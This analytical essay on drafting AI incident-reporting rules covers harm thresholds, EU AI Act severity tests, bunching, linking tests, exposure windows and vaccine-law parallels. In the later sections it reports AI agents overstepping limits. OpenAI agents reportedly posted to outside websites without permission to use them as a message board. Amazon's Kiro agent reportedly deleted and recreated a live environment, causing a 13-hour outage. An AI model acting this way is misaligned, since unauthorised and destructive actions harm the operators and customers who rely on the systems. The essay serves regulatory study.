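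A rule that the FCC abolished in 2004 shows why a lower threshold for AI incidents may not be useful. It required companies to report outages caused by fire that affected as few as 1,000 lines. Companies filed few such reports, nearly all of them about very minor outages, and the large fires met the general threshold anyway. A lower threshold for one cause is worthwhile only if small incidents provide information that large ones don't. That seems more likely for new software than for fires, but a drafter should set a date to check whether it is true.

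### Money

A dollar threshold can combine different kinds of damage, such as a burnt house and a wrecked pump. The US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) uses dollar thresholds for pipeline leaks. Gas pipeline operators must report a leak that causes at least $149,700 of property damage. The threshold for oil and other hazardous liquids is still $50,000, but PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026) proposes raising it to $149,700 and adjusting it for inflation after that.

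A fixed dollar threshold becomes stricter each year without anyone intending it. As repairs get more expensive, smaller leaks become reportable, so the number of reportable incidents can rise even if pipelines are no less safe. PHMSA already corrects for this when it studies trends by leaving out incidents that cost less than $50,000 in 1984 dollars.

PHMSA's proposal also changes which costs count. Repairing a gas leak under a street may require permits and the removal of undamaged pavement. Suppose the damage comes to $100,000 and the permits and pavement to another $60,000. The operator must report the leak if the full $160,000 counts, but not if the access costs are excluded, as PHMSA proposes. An AI rule with a money threshold would also need to specify whether to count costs such as lost sales, staff overtime and retraining the model. Otherwise each company will decide for itself, and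 companies that would rather not report will count fewer costs.

Two campaign groups, the Pipeline Safety Trust and the Environmental Defense Fund, objected to an earlier version because it would reduce the data available to the public. But PHMSA expects to lose only about five reports a year out of more than 370, and those leaks released less than four gallons on average. Operators must still report any fire, explosion, death or hospital stay, and most leaks of five gallons or more. A money threshold does little harm alongside criteria like these, but it would be a poor choice on its own because the same fire costs more in an expensive suburb than in a trailer park.

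### The AI Act's severity tests

The EU's AI Act defines serious incidents by the kind of harm involved and sets no numerical threshold for its size. The 2026 amendments did not change this definition, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* adds some detail.

| Harm | What would count as serious |
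|---|---|
| Health | Death; a life-threatening condition; temporary or permanent impairment of the body; a hospital stay, or a longer one |
| Critical infrastructure | A possible threat to life or basic supplies, destruction of key infrastructure, or disruption of social and economic activity, provided that the disruption is also irreversible |
| Fundamental rights | Significant interference with protected rights on a large scale |
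| Property | Damage that leaves the property unusable for its purpose and exceeds 5% of the purchase price |
| Environment | Contamination or disruption of ecosystems, judged by its extent, duration and reversibility |

These tests differ greatly in strictness. A broken wrist is a temporary impairment of the body, so a single one could make an incident serious. The 5% threshold for property depends on what the property cost. Damage of €100 to a €1,000 phone would qualify if the phone no longer worked, while €40 million of damage to a €1 billion power station would fall below 5%. The draft also asks authorities to consider monetary value and wider effects, so they might still treat the power station damage as serious, but a provider could argue that it isn't.

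The infrastructure test is the hardest to meet. The draft treats a disruption as irreversible if, for example, it requires physical infrastructure to be rebuilt, destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available, or permanently disables a substation that would take years to replace. Contamination and the loss of essential records also count.

Almost every blackout fails a test that requires irreversible disruption, because the disruption ends when engineers restore the power. If an AI controller trips several major lines and 10 million customers lose electricity for ten hours, the outage totals 100 million customer-hours, 2,000 times the smallest outage that meets the federal customer criterion. It is still reversible if no equipment burns out. An incident in which an AI system overloads and destroys a large transformer could pass the test if a replacement takes three years to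 arrive, even if a second line restores the town's power within an hour.

Under the draft, a provider that does not know after two days whether the damage is irreversible should file an initial report. This does not help with an ordinary blackout, because everyone knows within hours that the power is back.

A very large blackout would probably hurt someone, and the health test would then apply. If a patient on a home ventilator died, the provider would have up to ten days to report it, but only if it heard about the death and suspected a link to its software. This is a slow and unreliable way for a regulator to learn that an AI controller has blacked out a region.

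In the electricity sector, the draft limits Article 73 to breaches of fundamental rights. One of its examples is an AI system that decides whose power to cut in a shortage and keeps cutting off poor areas because it uses a proxy for household income. That would be reportable as discrimination, while an accidental blackout of the whole city would be reported to other authorities under the EU's laws on cybersecurity (NIS2) and the resilience of critical services (CER). Neither law requires irreversible damage, so those authorities should hear of the blackout within 24 hours, though they might not be told about the AI system.

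This exemption may not cover software vendors. The Act grants it to systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties, and a company that only sells software to a utility may not have such duties. Another passage of the draft guidance seems to assume that these vendors must still report under the Act. Under that passage, a vendor that learns that a utility has reported a severe disruption under NIS2, and that the vendor's AI system caused it, should also treat the disruption as a serious incident, provided it is irreversible. The irreversibility condition would exclude nearly every blackout from what these vendors must report.

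The Commission cannot remove "irreversible" through guidance, because the word is in the Act, but drafters elsewhere can leave it out. The OECD definition requires only "disruption" of critical infrastructure for an ordinary AI incident and reserves "serious and irreversible" for a higher category. A drafter could use the ordinary definition and add a minimum number of customer-hours.

### Bunching and splitting

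A numerical cut-off gives people a reason to end up just below it. Economists call the resulting cluster "bunching". Some bunching is welcome, as when a repair crew hurries to restore service within 30 minutes. Some comes from uncertain estimates. First-day customer counts can be wrong by 20% or more, so if the cut-off is 50,000 customers, a manager can honestly choose an estimate of 49,000 over one of 51,000 and avoid having to file a report.

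Bunching is hard to see in the reports because incidents just below the threshold are not reported. The regulator needs a separate count, such as one from utilities' public outage maps. In an invented example with a threshold of 50,000 customers, that count shows 24 outages affecting 45,000 to 50,000 customers and only 9 affecting 50,000 to 55,000. Larger outages are less common, but the numbers should fall gradually, perhaps from 18 to 15. A sharp drop at exactly 50,000 would justify an audit, though it would not prove cheating. One simple remedy is to ask for estimates as a range and require a report whenever the top of the range crosses the threshold.

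The other way to stay below a threshold is to split one incident into several. If an AI controller cuts off 20,000 customers in each of three districts within an hour, the utility can log three outages of 20,000 or one of 60,000. Similarly, telephone service that fails for 25 minutes, returns for five and fails for another 25 reaches the 30-minute minimum only if the company adds the two failures together.

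A drafter can prevent most of this by defining what counts as one event. For example, a rule could count outages within 24 hours as one event, and add together the customers affected, if staff or equipment acted on outputs from the same AI system in each outage. Nobody would have to prove a common cause first. The rule would sometimes combine unrelated outages, especially during a storm, but the result would be one unnecessary report.

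Companies may also want to combine incidents in one report to save work. According to act legal, providers of general-purpose models that do this in the EU must still meet the deadline for the earliest incident, so they cannot delay the first report while they wait for more incidents to add.

### When a report is worth its cost

The size of the harm should also affect how strong the link to the AI system has to be. Under the cost rule from the previous section, a report is worth filing when the probability of AI involvement, p, exceeds the cost of the report, C, divided by the value of a true one, B:

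p > C ÷ B

B usually grows with the size of the incident, because a repeat would do more damage. Suppose that each report of a true case prevents one-tenth of a similar incident on average, and that a report costs $2,000.

| Harm in the incident | Value of a true report (B) | Report if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $4,000 | 50% |
| $400,000 | $40,000 | 5% |
| $4 million | $400,000 | 0.5% |

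Engineers cannot put a reliable probability on each outage, so a written rule has to use a linking test instead. A drafter can compare tests by adding up the value of all the reports each one produces:

net value = B × true cases reported − C × reports filed

In this invented example, an AI tool was in use during 300 of a year's 1,000 outages and contributed to 12. A report again costs $2,000, and a true case is worth $40,000.

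| Linking test | Reports | True cases | Recall | Precision | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 300 | 12 | 100% | 4% | −$120,000 |
| Suspicion | 40 | 9 | 75% | 23% | $280,000 |
| But-for | 6 | 5 | 42% | 83% | $188,000 |

The suspicion test is the best choice, although more than three-quarters of its reports are false alarms. Compared with the but-for test, it adds 34 reports and finds 4 more true cases. The added reports cost $68,000, or $17,000 for each extra case, well under $40,000. Moving from suspicion to a presence test adds 260 reports and finds 3 more true cases, at about $173,000 each, which is far too much.

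These costs per extra case are also the points at which the best test changes:

| Value of a true case | Best test |
|---|---|
| Under $2,400 | None, since reports cost more than they are worth |
| $2,400 to $17,000 | But-for |
| $17,000 to about $173,000 | Suspicion |
| Above about $173,000 | Presence |

The linking test should become looser as the harm grows, as the AI Act's test already does for deaths. Loosening it for the largest incidents is also cheap because there are so few of them. If 20 of the 1,000 outages were very large and the tool was in use during 6 of those, applying a presence test to the 20 would cost $12,000 a year.

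### Changing the assumptions

Drafters who use this calculation will have to guess most of the inputs. The next table varies one assumption at a time.

| Change | Presence | Suspicion | But-for | Best test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$120,000 | $280,000 | $188,000 | Suspicion |
| A report costs $1,050 | $165,000 | $318,000 | $194,000 | Suspicion |
| A report costs $50 | $465,000 | $358,000 | $200,000 | Presence |
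| The tool was in use in only 80 outages | $320,000 | $280,000 | $188,000 | Presence |
| Suspicion finds 6 true cases, not 9 | −$120,000 | $160,000 | $188,000 | But-for |
| After the fifth, each true case is worth $5,000 | −$365,000 | $140,000 | $188,000 | But-for |
| The but-for test also requires a $5,000 study of each of the 40 suspected outages | −$120,000 | $280,000 | −$12,000 | Suspicion |

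The cost of a report is the easiest number to check. PHMSA expects its proposal to save pipeline operators $5,235 a year by removing about five reports, or roughly $1,050 per report. That figure covers only the operator's costs, and a leak is easier to describe than a software failure, so $2,000 seems reasonable for a separate AI report. Adding a few questions to an outage form that utilities must already file would cost much less. At $50 a report, even a presence test is worthwhile, which supports using a loose test such as association for those outages.

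The weakest assumption is the number of true cases a suspicion test finds. The test must find at least 7 of the 12 to beat the but-for test, and engineers who are reluctant to suspect their own company's software could easily find fewer. That is a reason to prefer a presence or association test, though the calculation includes neither.

The choice of test also depends on how much a regulator learns from each additional report. If all 12 cases come from the same fault, the first few reports are enough and the strictest test does best. But in the cases that a but-for test misses, the AI's role tends to be partial or disputed, and after five clear failures a regulator may learn more from one of these cases than from a sixth clear failure.

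The calculation also somewhat overstates the but-for test's advantage in two of these rows, because it includes the cost of writing and reading reports but not the cost of the analysis that the test requires. If that analysis costs $5,000 for each suspected outage, the but-for test loses money.

The exact dollar figures therefore shouldn't carry much weight, and the $40,000 has no real data behind it at all. The general conclusion is sturdier. If a looser test adds some number of reports and finds at least one more true case, it becomes the better choice once:

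B ÷ C > extra reports ÷ extra true cases

As harm grows, B grows and the cost of a report stays about the same, so the looser test is justified once the harm is large enough. The exceptions are when the stricter test already finds every true case, or when engineers investigate large incidents so thoroughly that the looser test adds almost nothing. The second exception is plausible for a national blackout, but the Camp Fire is missing from the ignition data, which is a reason not to count on it.

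### Near misses

Incident reports are useful because they help prevent future incidents, so the harm an incident caused is only a rough guide to how useful its report would be. If an AI tool recommends opening the wrong breaker and an alert operator refuses, nobody loses power, but the next operator may accept the same recommendation. Under a threshold based on actual harm, the refused recommendation would not be reportable.

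Some rules cover events that could have caused harm but did not, as the FDA's does for dangerous device malfunctions. Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it has caused severe disruption or "is capable of causing" it, and critical entities under CER must report incidents that could significantly disrupt essential services. This wording is broad, since almost any wrong output could cause harm if enough other things go wrong. A company can then report everything or, more probably, decide that very little qualifies.

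A narrower approach is to apply the ordinary harm threshold to the harm that would have occurred if people had followed a rejected AI recommendation. In another invented example, operators reject 2,000 of an AI tool's switching recommendations in a year, most of them for routine reasons. Utilities can simulate the effect of opening a breaker, so software could test each rejected recommendation against the state of the grid at that moment. If 15 of them would have cut off more than 50,000 customers, the utility would report those 15. This works for switching because the physics is well understood, but it would not work for a rejected medical diagnosis because nobody can simulate what would have happened to the patient.

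For other systems, a drafter can list particular events that are reportable whatever harm follows. One case suggests why this could be useful. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that a group of its AI agents had written to several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, and used them as a message board. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, compared the event with the AI Act's severity tests and found it met none. Nobody had died, no infrastructure had failed, no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental rights, and posts on an abandoned wiki fall far short of serious harm to property. This is the view of one commentator at a training company, and no regulator has ruled on it, but the definition is hard to read any other way.

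OpenAI concluded that it needs to disclose more of this kind of behaviour. Hennis, citing Reuters, writes that company officials had known about the episode for weeks. A rule that listed "an AI agent wrote to an outside system without permission" as a reportable event would have covered the episode without any argument about harm. But such a list contains only behaviour that somebody has already thought of.

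### Sampling small incidents

Regulators can also learn about incidents below the threshold by investigating a random sample of them. Suppose a region has 20,000 small outages a year and the regulator picks 1 in 50, or 400, for a full report on any AI involvement. If an AI system contributed to 6 of the 400, the estimate for all small outages is:

6 × 50 = 300

The estimate has a wide range, from roughly 110 to 650, because it is based on only 6 cases. The regulator would still learn that small outages include hundreds of AI cases, when the threshold alone would have shown none. At $2,000 per report, the sample would cost $800,000, compared with $40 million for reports on all 20,000 outages. If the sample contained no AI cases, the true number would probably be below about 150.

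The regulator has to select the outages, and only after they have happened. If utilities chose, they might pick the simple ones, and if they knew in advance which week or district counted, they might be more careful during that week or in that district.

A better design would give larger outages a higher chance of selection:

chance of selection = customers affected ÷ 50,000, up to a maximum of 100%

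An outage affecting 5,000 customers would have a 10% chance of being selected, and each one selected would count as ten when the regulator calculates totals. If the 20,000 small outages affected an average of 250 customers each, this would produce about 100 reports a year, a quarter as many as the simple sample. Estimates of the number of cases would be less precise, because a very small outage, if selected, would count as hundreds.

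This design also removes most of the reward for bunching and splitting. Lowering an estimate from 50,000 customers to 49,000 would reduce the chance of having to report only from 100% to 98%. Splitting an outage that affects 30,000 customers into three of 10,000 would replace one 60% chance with three 20% chances, leaving the expected number of reports at 0.6.

Sampling is too slow and patchy to give early warning, and it will usually miss a rare but catastrophic fault. It also requires a list of small incidents to draw from. Utilities can often provide one, and in 2021 PG&E was already recording fires too small to report. Hospitals have no list of the tumours that software missed, so they would have to sample from all the scans the software marked as normal and ask radiologists to reread them.

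## Catching harm that appears late or only across many cases

A driving system that steers badly causes a crash within seconds, so a 30-second window suits it. Inspection, forecasting and maintenance models can do harm much later. A model that checks photographs may pass a worn clamp that fails four months later, and a model that postpones a machine's service may contribute to a breakdown the following year. Other harm can't be detected from a single incident, because the AI system only makes an ordinary kind of failure somewhat more common.

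### Choosing a fixed look-back window

The look-back window is the period before the harm in which use of the AI system counts as a link. Suppose an AI system inspects photographs of a utility's power lines and misses 10 worn parts, each of which later starts a fire. The delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, meaning that a worn part has the same chance of failing on each day it stays in place. A window of w days catches this share of the fires:

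share caught = 1 − e^(−w ÷ 60)

Two fires a month also start on the same lines for unrelated reasons. All these figures are invented for illustration.

| Window | Fires from missed parts | Unrelated fires | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0 | 0 | – |
| 30 days | 3.9 | 2 | 66% |
| 90 days | 7.8 | 6 | 56% |
| 180 days | 9.5 | 12 | 44% |
| 365 days | 10.0 | 24 | 29% |

Each month added to the reporting window brings in two more unrelated fires but fewer and fewer that involve AI. If a report costs €2,000 and a true case is worth €40,000, as in the earlier cost example, a fire is worth reporting while the chance of AI involvement exceeds 5%. Here that chance falls to 5% after about 230 days, so the best fixed window would be nearly eight months.

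A drafter needs the average delay to calculate this, and nobody knows it for a new AI system. If the mean were 300 days instead of 60, the 180-day window would catch 4.5 of the 10 fires instead of 9.5. A single window also has to cover very different systems. Eight months is far too long for a forecast of tomorrow afternoon's demand, and too short for a cancer that takes years to appear.

### Ending the window when the output is replaced

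The drafter can instead use an exposure interval, which starts when staff or equipment rely on an AI output and ends when something replaces that output. For the dying tree in the earlier example, the interval would run until the next inspection. The drafter doesn't have to guess how long the harm takes to appear, and the utility can find both dates in its records.

| AI output | Harm covered | The interval ends when |
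|---|---|---|
| A photograph of a line marked as sound | A fire or outage that starts at that part | Someone inspects the part again, or a crew replaces it |
| A demand forecast | A power shortage in the hours it covered | The utility has reversed decisions based on it, such as leaving a power station off |
| Advice to postpone a transformer's service | Failure of that transformer | An engineer next tests it |
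| A scan marked as normal | A later diagnosis of disease in the same part of the body | A radiologist reads a newer scan of that area |

With yearly inspections, the interval for the power lines would match the 365-day window and include the same 24 unrelated fires. Applying the second column of the table removes most of them. If 18 of the 24 came from lightning, cars hitting poles or parts the system had never examined, only 6 would remain, and precision would rise from 29% to about 62% without losing any real cases.

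The rule should define "replace" so that only a new observation counts. Otherwise, a utility could start a new interval every day by rerunning the model on the same old photographs. Even with a new observation, a model that missed a worn clamp once may well miss it again, so if the same model did both inspections, the report should list both outputs.

Some damage also outlasts the output that caused it. If a model postpones a transformer's oil change and the transformer wears badly in the meantime, a later oil change does not undo the wear, so the transformer's interval in the table ends with a test of its condition instead of the next service. Some outputs are never replaced, as when a patient has only one scan. Their intervals need an upper limit based on how long the harm can take to appear.

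### A separate window for each type of harm

American vaccine law already sets such limits. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) publishes a table of the events that health professionals must report after a vaccination, with a time window for each. The *Vaccine injury table* in the Code of Federal Regulations contains a similar list for deciding who receives compensation.

| Event after vaccination | Window for reporting | Window for compensation |
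|---|---|---|
| Fainting | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction | 3 days | 4 hours |
| Brain inflammation or dysfunction after a whooping cough vaccine | 7 days | 72 hours |
| A type of bowel obstruction after a rotavirus vaccine | 1 to 21 days | 1 to 21 days |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a flu vaccine | 3 to 42 days | 3 to 42 days |
| Measles in a person with a weak immune system, if a laboratory finds the vaccine strain | No limit | No limit |
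| The same, if nobody tested the strain or the test was inconclusive | 12 months | 12 months |

The two measles rows are the most useful for an AI rule. If a laboratory finds the vaccine strain, it has physical evidence of the link, so timing no longer matters. The 12-month window substitutes for that evidence. Similarly, an AI rule could make an incident reportable, no matter how much time had gone by, if the records show that the system passed the part that later failed. If the records are missing, a fixed window would apply to every failure of that kind, so a utility would gain little by losing its logs.

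Some windows also have a minimum, so Guillain-Barré syndrome that begins the day after a flu vaccination starts too soon to be on the list. It would probably be a mistake to exclude fires in the first few days after an inspection on the similar ground that no crew could yet have repaired a part the system flagged. That exclusion would avoid few reports and would hide real misses.

For several events, the reporting window is wider than the compensation window. This makes sense because the compensation table has a much greater legal effect. The law presumes that the vaccine caused a listed injury if it began within the compensation window, while other claimants have to prove causation (Federal Register, 2017). A report creates no such presumption, and CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* states that a report does not mean the vaccine caused the event.

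The table is also only a minimum. VAERS encourages health professionals to report any significant event, listed or not, even if they aren't certain the vaccine caused it. Manufacturers must report every adverse event they learn of.

People drafting reporting rules for AI will have less evidence to work with. A vaccination happens once, on a known date, and doctors know roughly how fast an allergic reaction develops. Nobody has comparable data on AI inspection or maintenance models, so the first reporting windows for them will be guesses. It would be sensible to start with wide windows and narrow them later. An earlier version of the VAERS table gave fainting, shoulder injuries and anaphylaxis 7 days each, the default period in the law that LSU's *Reporting Duties* reproduces. The current table gives fainting an hour, shoulder injuries two days and anaphylaxis three days.

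### The probability that a system caused one case

A longer window does not help when each case looks ordinary. Suppose ten hospitals use AI software to read scans, and in one year they diagnose 300 cancers late. Without the software, they would have diagnosed 200 late. The relative risk (RR) is the rate with the software divided by the rate without it, here 300 ÷ 200 = 1.5.

If R₁ is the rate with the system and R₀ the rate without it, the excess is R₁ − R₀. As a share of all the cases that occur with the system, the excess is:

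probability of causation = (R₁ − R₀) ÷ R₁ = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

For the hospitals, this is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one-third. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, each of the 300 has a one-third chance of being due to the software. None passes a more-likely-than-not test, so the hospitals report nothing, even though the software delayed the diagnosis of about 100 patients. The earlier switching-tool example, with 6 errors instead of 4, has the same relative risk and the same result.

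The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The hospitals would have had 200 late diagnoses without the software. If they bought it because they were already overworked, some of the excess has another cause.
- Staff look for late diagnoses equally hard with and without the software.
- The software prevents no late diagnoses. If it prevented 50 and caused 150, the total would still be 300 (200 − 50 + 150), but the true share would be one-half.
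- The software does not merely bring forward harm that would have happened later.
- Nothing is known about a particular patient that makes the software a more or less likely cause.

The last of these is the easiest to relax. If a radiologist rereads the first scan and finds an obvious tumour, that patient's probability rises far above one-third. If the tumour isn't visible even in hindsight, the probability drops close to zero.

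### One set of data, many answers

An American court had to apply this formula to real data after some of the people the federal government vaccinated against swine flu in 1976 developed Guillain-Barré syndrome. *Cook v. United States* (Schwarzer, 1982), the decision in three of the resulting lawsuits, describes how the risk changed with time. Unvaccinated people developed the disease at an estimated rate of 0.22 cases per million per week. Among vaccinated people, the rate peaked at nearly 3.5 in the third week after the injection, which gives a relative risk of about 16 and a probability of causation of about 94%.

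The rate then fell, and shortly before the tenth week it dropped below twice the rate in unvaccinated people. A relative risk of 2 means a 50% probability that the vaccine caused a given case, so the government accepted liability for cases that began within ten weeks. The three people in the lawsuits had fallen ill twelve and a half to thirteen and a half weeks after vaccination.

Their case depended on cases that nobody had reported. The government stopped the vaccinations in December 1976, and reports fell sharply. Among unvaccinated people the reported rate halved at once, though there was no reason to think the disease itself had become rarer. An economist for the plaintiffs corrected for this and estimated a rate of 0.79 for people vaccinated 13 to 18 weeks earlier. Whether that was high enough depended on the baseline:

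| Baseline rate | Where it came from | Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | The lowest study in evidence | 4.2 | 76% |
| 0.24 | The plaintiffs' economist | 3.3 | 70% |
| 0.31 | The government expert's minimum | 2.5 | 61% |
| 0.44 | The highest study in evidence | 1.8 | 44% |

Schwarzer found no sound way to choose one baseline and ruled for the government because the plaintiffs had not shown a rate above twice the top of the reasonable range. The 0.79 figure was doubtful because it came from a few late cases and an untestable assumption about missing reports. The government's expert, using a baseline of 0.31 and no correction, thought the probability fell below half after five or six weeks, while the plaintiffs' economist thought it stayed above half for at least eighteen weeks.

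These experts had what Schwarzer calls the most thorough national study of the disease ever made, and they still disagreed by a factor of three about the window. Much of the trouble was that nobody had accurately measured the disease's ordinary rate before the vaccinations began. A utility or hospital can avoid this problem by counting failures for a year or two before it installs an AI system.

### Criticism of the formula

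Epidemiologists have long objected to using this formula for individuals. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, Greenland (1999) calls the unqualified version one of the most common errors that experts make in court, and notes that it has entered precedents and legislation.

The main objection to the formula concerns timing. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, explains that courts also count something as a cause if the harm would have happened later without it. The formula works only if such cases are rare compared with those where the harm would never have happened otherwise. When they are common, it gives too low a probability. According to *Causal models in epidemiology*, the usual methods underestimate the share of cases caused, and the size of the error is unknown.

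*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with four people that shows how large the error can be. Two are exposed, and each has an unexposed twin. In one pair, both twins die during the study, the exposed twin first. In the other pair, both survive. Half of the exposed people and half of the unexposed people have died, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, even though the exposure brought one death forward. Similarly, a maintenance model might cause a transformer to fail in March instead of November without changing the yearly count of failures.

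Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, defends the formula. It accepts that such objections may be true but argues that whoever raises them should supply evidence. Researchers could then study the affected subgroup, and the relative-risk argument would apply again within it. This is reasonable in a lawsuit, where one side has the burden of proof, but less convincing for a new AI system, because no one has done the studies yet.

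Reporting rules can mostly avoid the dispute by applying the formula to groups. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for American judges, explains that epidemiology is mainly about whether something can cause a disease, not whether it did so in a particular person. A regulator deciding whether to investigate scan-reading software does not need to know which 100 of the 300 patients it harmed. If the comparison between hospitals is fair, 100 is more likely to be too low than too high, because the comparison would miss harm offset by cases the software prevented, and harm to patients whose cases it merely brought forward.

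### Reporting a rise in the rate

Article 88 of the EU's 2017 medical device regulation requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and expose people to unacceptable risk. Manufacturers compare the figures with the frequency they predicted in the product's documentation. If scan-reading software normally sends 10% of healthy patients for a needless second scan, a rise to 14% might be reportable even though no single case is.

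A general AI rule should cover serious harm too, because late cancer diagnoses are serious and still look ordinary one at a time. It could set a control limit, a count so high that chance would rarely produce it. If cases occur independently, a common limit is:

control limit = expected count + 3 × √(expected count)

In the example of the ten hospitals, suppose that each has 30 late diagnoses a year on average when 20 would be normal.

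| What the regulator counts | Expected | Control limit | Average with the software | Chance of crossing the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital for a year | 20 | 33.4 | 30 | 26% |
| Ten hospitals for a month | 16.7 | 28.9 | 25 | 24% |
| Ten hospitals for three months | 50 | 71.2 | 75 | 65% |
| Ten hospitals for a year | 200 | 242.4 | 300 | Over 99% |

A single hospital would usually see nothing wrong, but the combined yearly count would almost certainly exceed the limit. The vendor or the regulator should therefore monitor the rate, because they can combine data from many users. Hospitals would have to send them the counts.

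Repeated testing creates false alarms. Suppose a regulator checks a harmless product every month, using a limit that chance alone crosses 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

With 50 harmless products, the regulator would expect about 30 false alarms a year. Setting a limit that harmless products cross by chance only once in 1,000 tests would reduce this to fewer than one, but the regulator would take longer to detect a real problem. Carrying each month's excess forward in a running total helps, because it adds up small, steady rises that separate monthly tests can miss.

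Outages need wider limits because they don't occur independently. One storm can cause 40 in a night. A utility could compare districts that use an AI controller with similar districts that don't, in the same weather. The comparison would be fairest if the utility chose at random which districts get the controller first. Once every district has it, the utility can compare results only with the past, as PG&E did in its figures for its fast-trip settings, and that weakened those figures.

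Under Article 88, the manufacturer chooses the statistical method and observation period and writes them into its surveillance plan. Fixing them in advance stops the manufacturer from trying several tests and reporting the most favorable result. But it could still choose a short period and a strict threshold that will seldom detect anything, so the regulator should approve the plan.

Wherever possible, the count should also come from the harm itself rather than from reports about AI. VAERS data come with warnings about under-reporting, biased reporting and the lack of rates for unvaccinated people. As with outages and crashes, a policy change can also change the count. In October 2026 the US health department announced a plan that includes paying doctors who report suspected vaccine side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Reports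 may well rise as a result.

A regulator that has only reports can compare their contents. The CDC (2022) lists the proportional reporting ratio among its methods for finding signals in VAERS. It divides the share of one product's reports that mention a certain harm by the same share for other products. Suppose 15% of reports about one inspection model (30 of 200) concern missed faults, compared with 5% for other models. The ratio is 3, which would justify a closer look. The regulator doesn't need to know how widely each model is used, but many complaints about another problem with that model, such as slow software, would lower the ratio.

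### Records for late attribution

None of this works unless the organisation can later find out which output it relied on. The U.S. Code's *Recording and reporting of information* requires anyone who gives a listed vaccine to enter the date, manufacturer, lot number and name of the person responsible in a permanent record. Investigators can use the lot number to find everyone else who received the same batch. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is the model version.

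An AI record would need somewhat more:

- **Version:** the exact model and its settings, including the score at which it flags a fault.
- **Inputs:** the photograph, scan or measurements that the model processed, so that an engineer can examine them again.
- **Output:** the full result with any score, because a part that narrowly passed differs from one that passed easily.
- **Reliance:** who or what acted on the output, when, and whether anyone overrode it.
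- **Subject:** the part or patient concerned, under the same identifier that the outage, fire or medical records use.

A shared identifier is easy to neglect. If the ignition record and the inspection log use the same pole number, software can search for earlier AI outputs after every fire, and the utility doesn't have to wait for somebody to suspect the model. The organisation also needs to keep records of outputs that led to no harm, since it can't calculate a rate from the failures alone.

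How long to keep these records follows from the exposure interval:

minimum period = exposure interval + time to discover the harm + time to investigate

For a line inspected every year, this might be 12 months plus one month plus another 12, or about two years. A scan repeated only after five years would need six or seven years. Under Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act, providers and users of high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. A hospital that kept them for only the minimum would have no logs from the original scan to examine if a doctor found a missed tumour eleven months later.

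Storage space is a fairly weak objection to keeping photographs, because a million 5-megabyte images take up 5 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Privacy is a stronger objection, because medical inputs identify patients and a record of who accepted which recommendation can be used to monitor staff. Letting only investigators see the records would reduce both privacy problems without losing the evidence.

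The old model can be harder to keep than the data. If a vendor runs the model on its own servers and retires it after a year, the utility has the photograph but cannot test how the model would have responded to a clearer one. Contracts should require the vendor to preserve each version for as long as the utility keeps the records. The U.S. Code places a comparable duty on vaccine manufacturers, who must keep distribution records by batch and submit them to the government on request.

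## Handling disputed causes, deadlines and corrections

People can disagree about whether an AI system caused harm even when good records show exactly what it did. Amazon and the Financial Times had such a disagreement in February 2026 about Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

### The Kiro dispute

Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh summarised the Financial Times's account for Reuters on 20 February. In December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes to a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. According to The Decoder, the newspaper's sources were four people familiar with the matter.

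Amazon publicly attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It had affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers had contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

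The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest. In both, an engineer used Kiro with permissions that were too broad. The Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that the engineer did not need a second person's approval, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The main disagreement, which more investigation would not settle, is over whether the agent's decision counts as a cause when a person gave it the power to act.

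The agent's decision was a but-for cause if the interruption would not have happened that day without it. If Kiro chose to delete the environment, its decision probably meets that test. The permissions were also necessary, so both were causes. Amazon's main argument is that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand, which is true but doesn't settle whether the agent's decision caused this interruption.

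The parties also disagree about a second incident, which employees told the Financial Times involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but the newspaper's article reports Amazon as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the problem stayed inside the company, but outsiders cannot check.

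### Two more disputes in 2026

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, until someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems had let a user's error spread too far.

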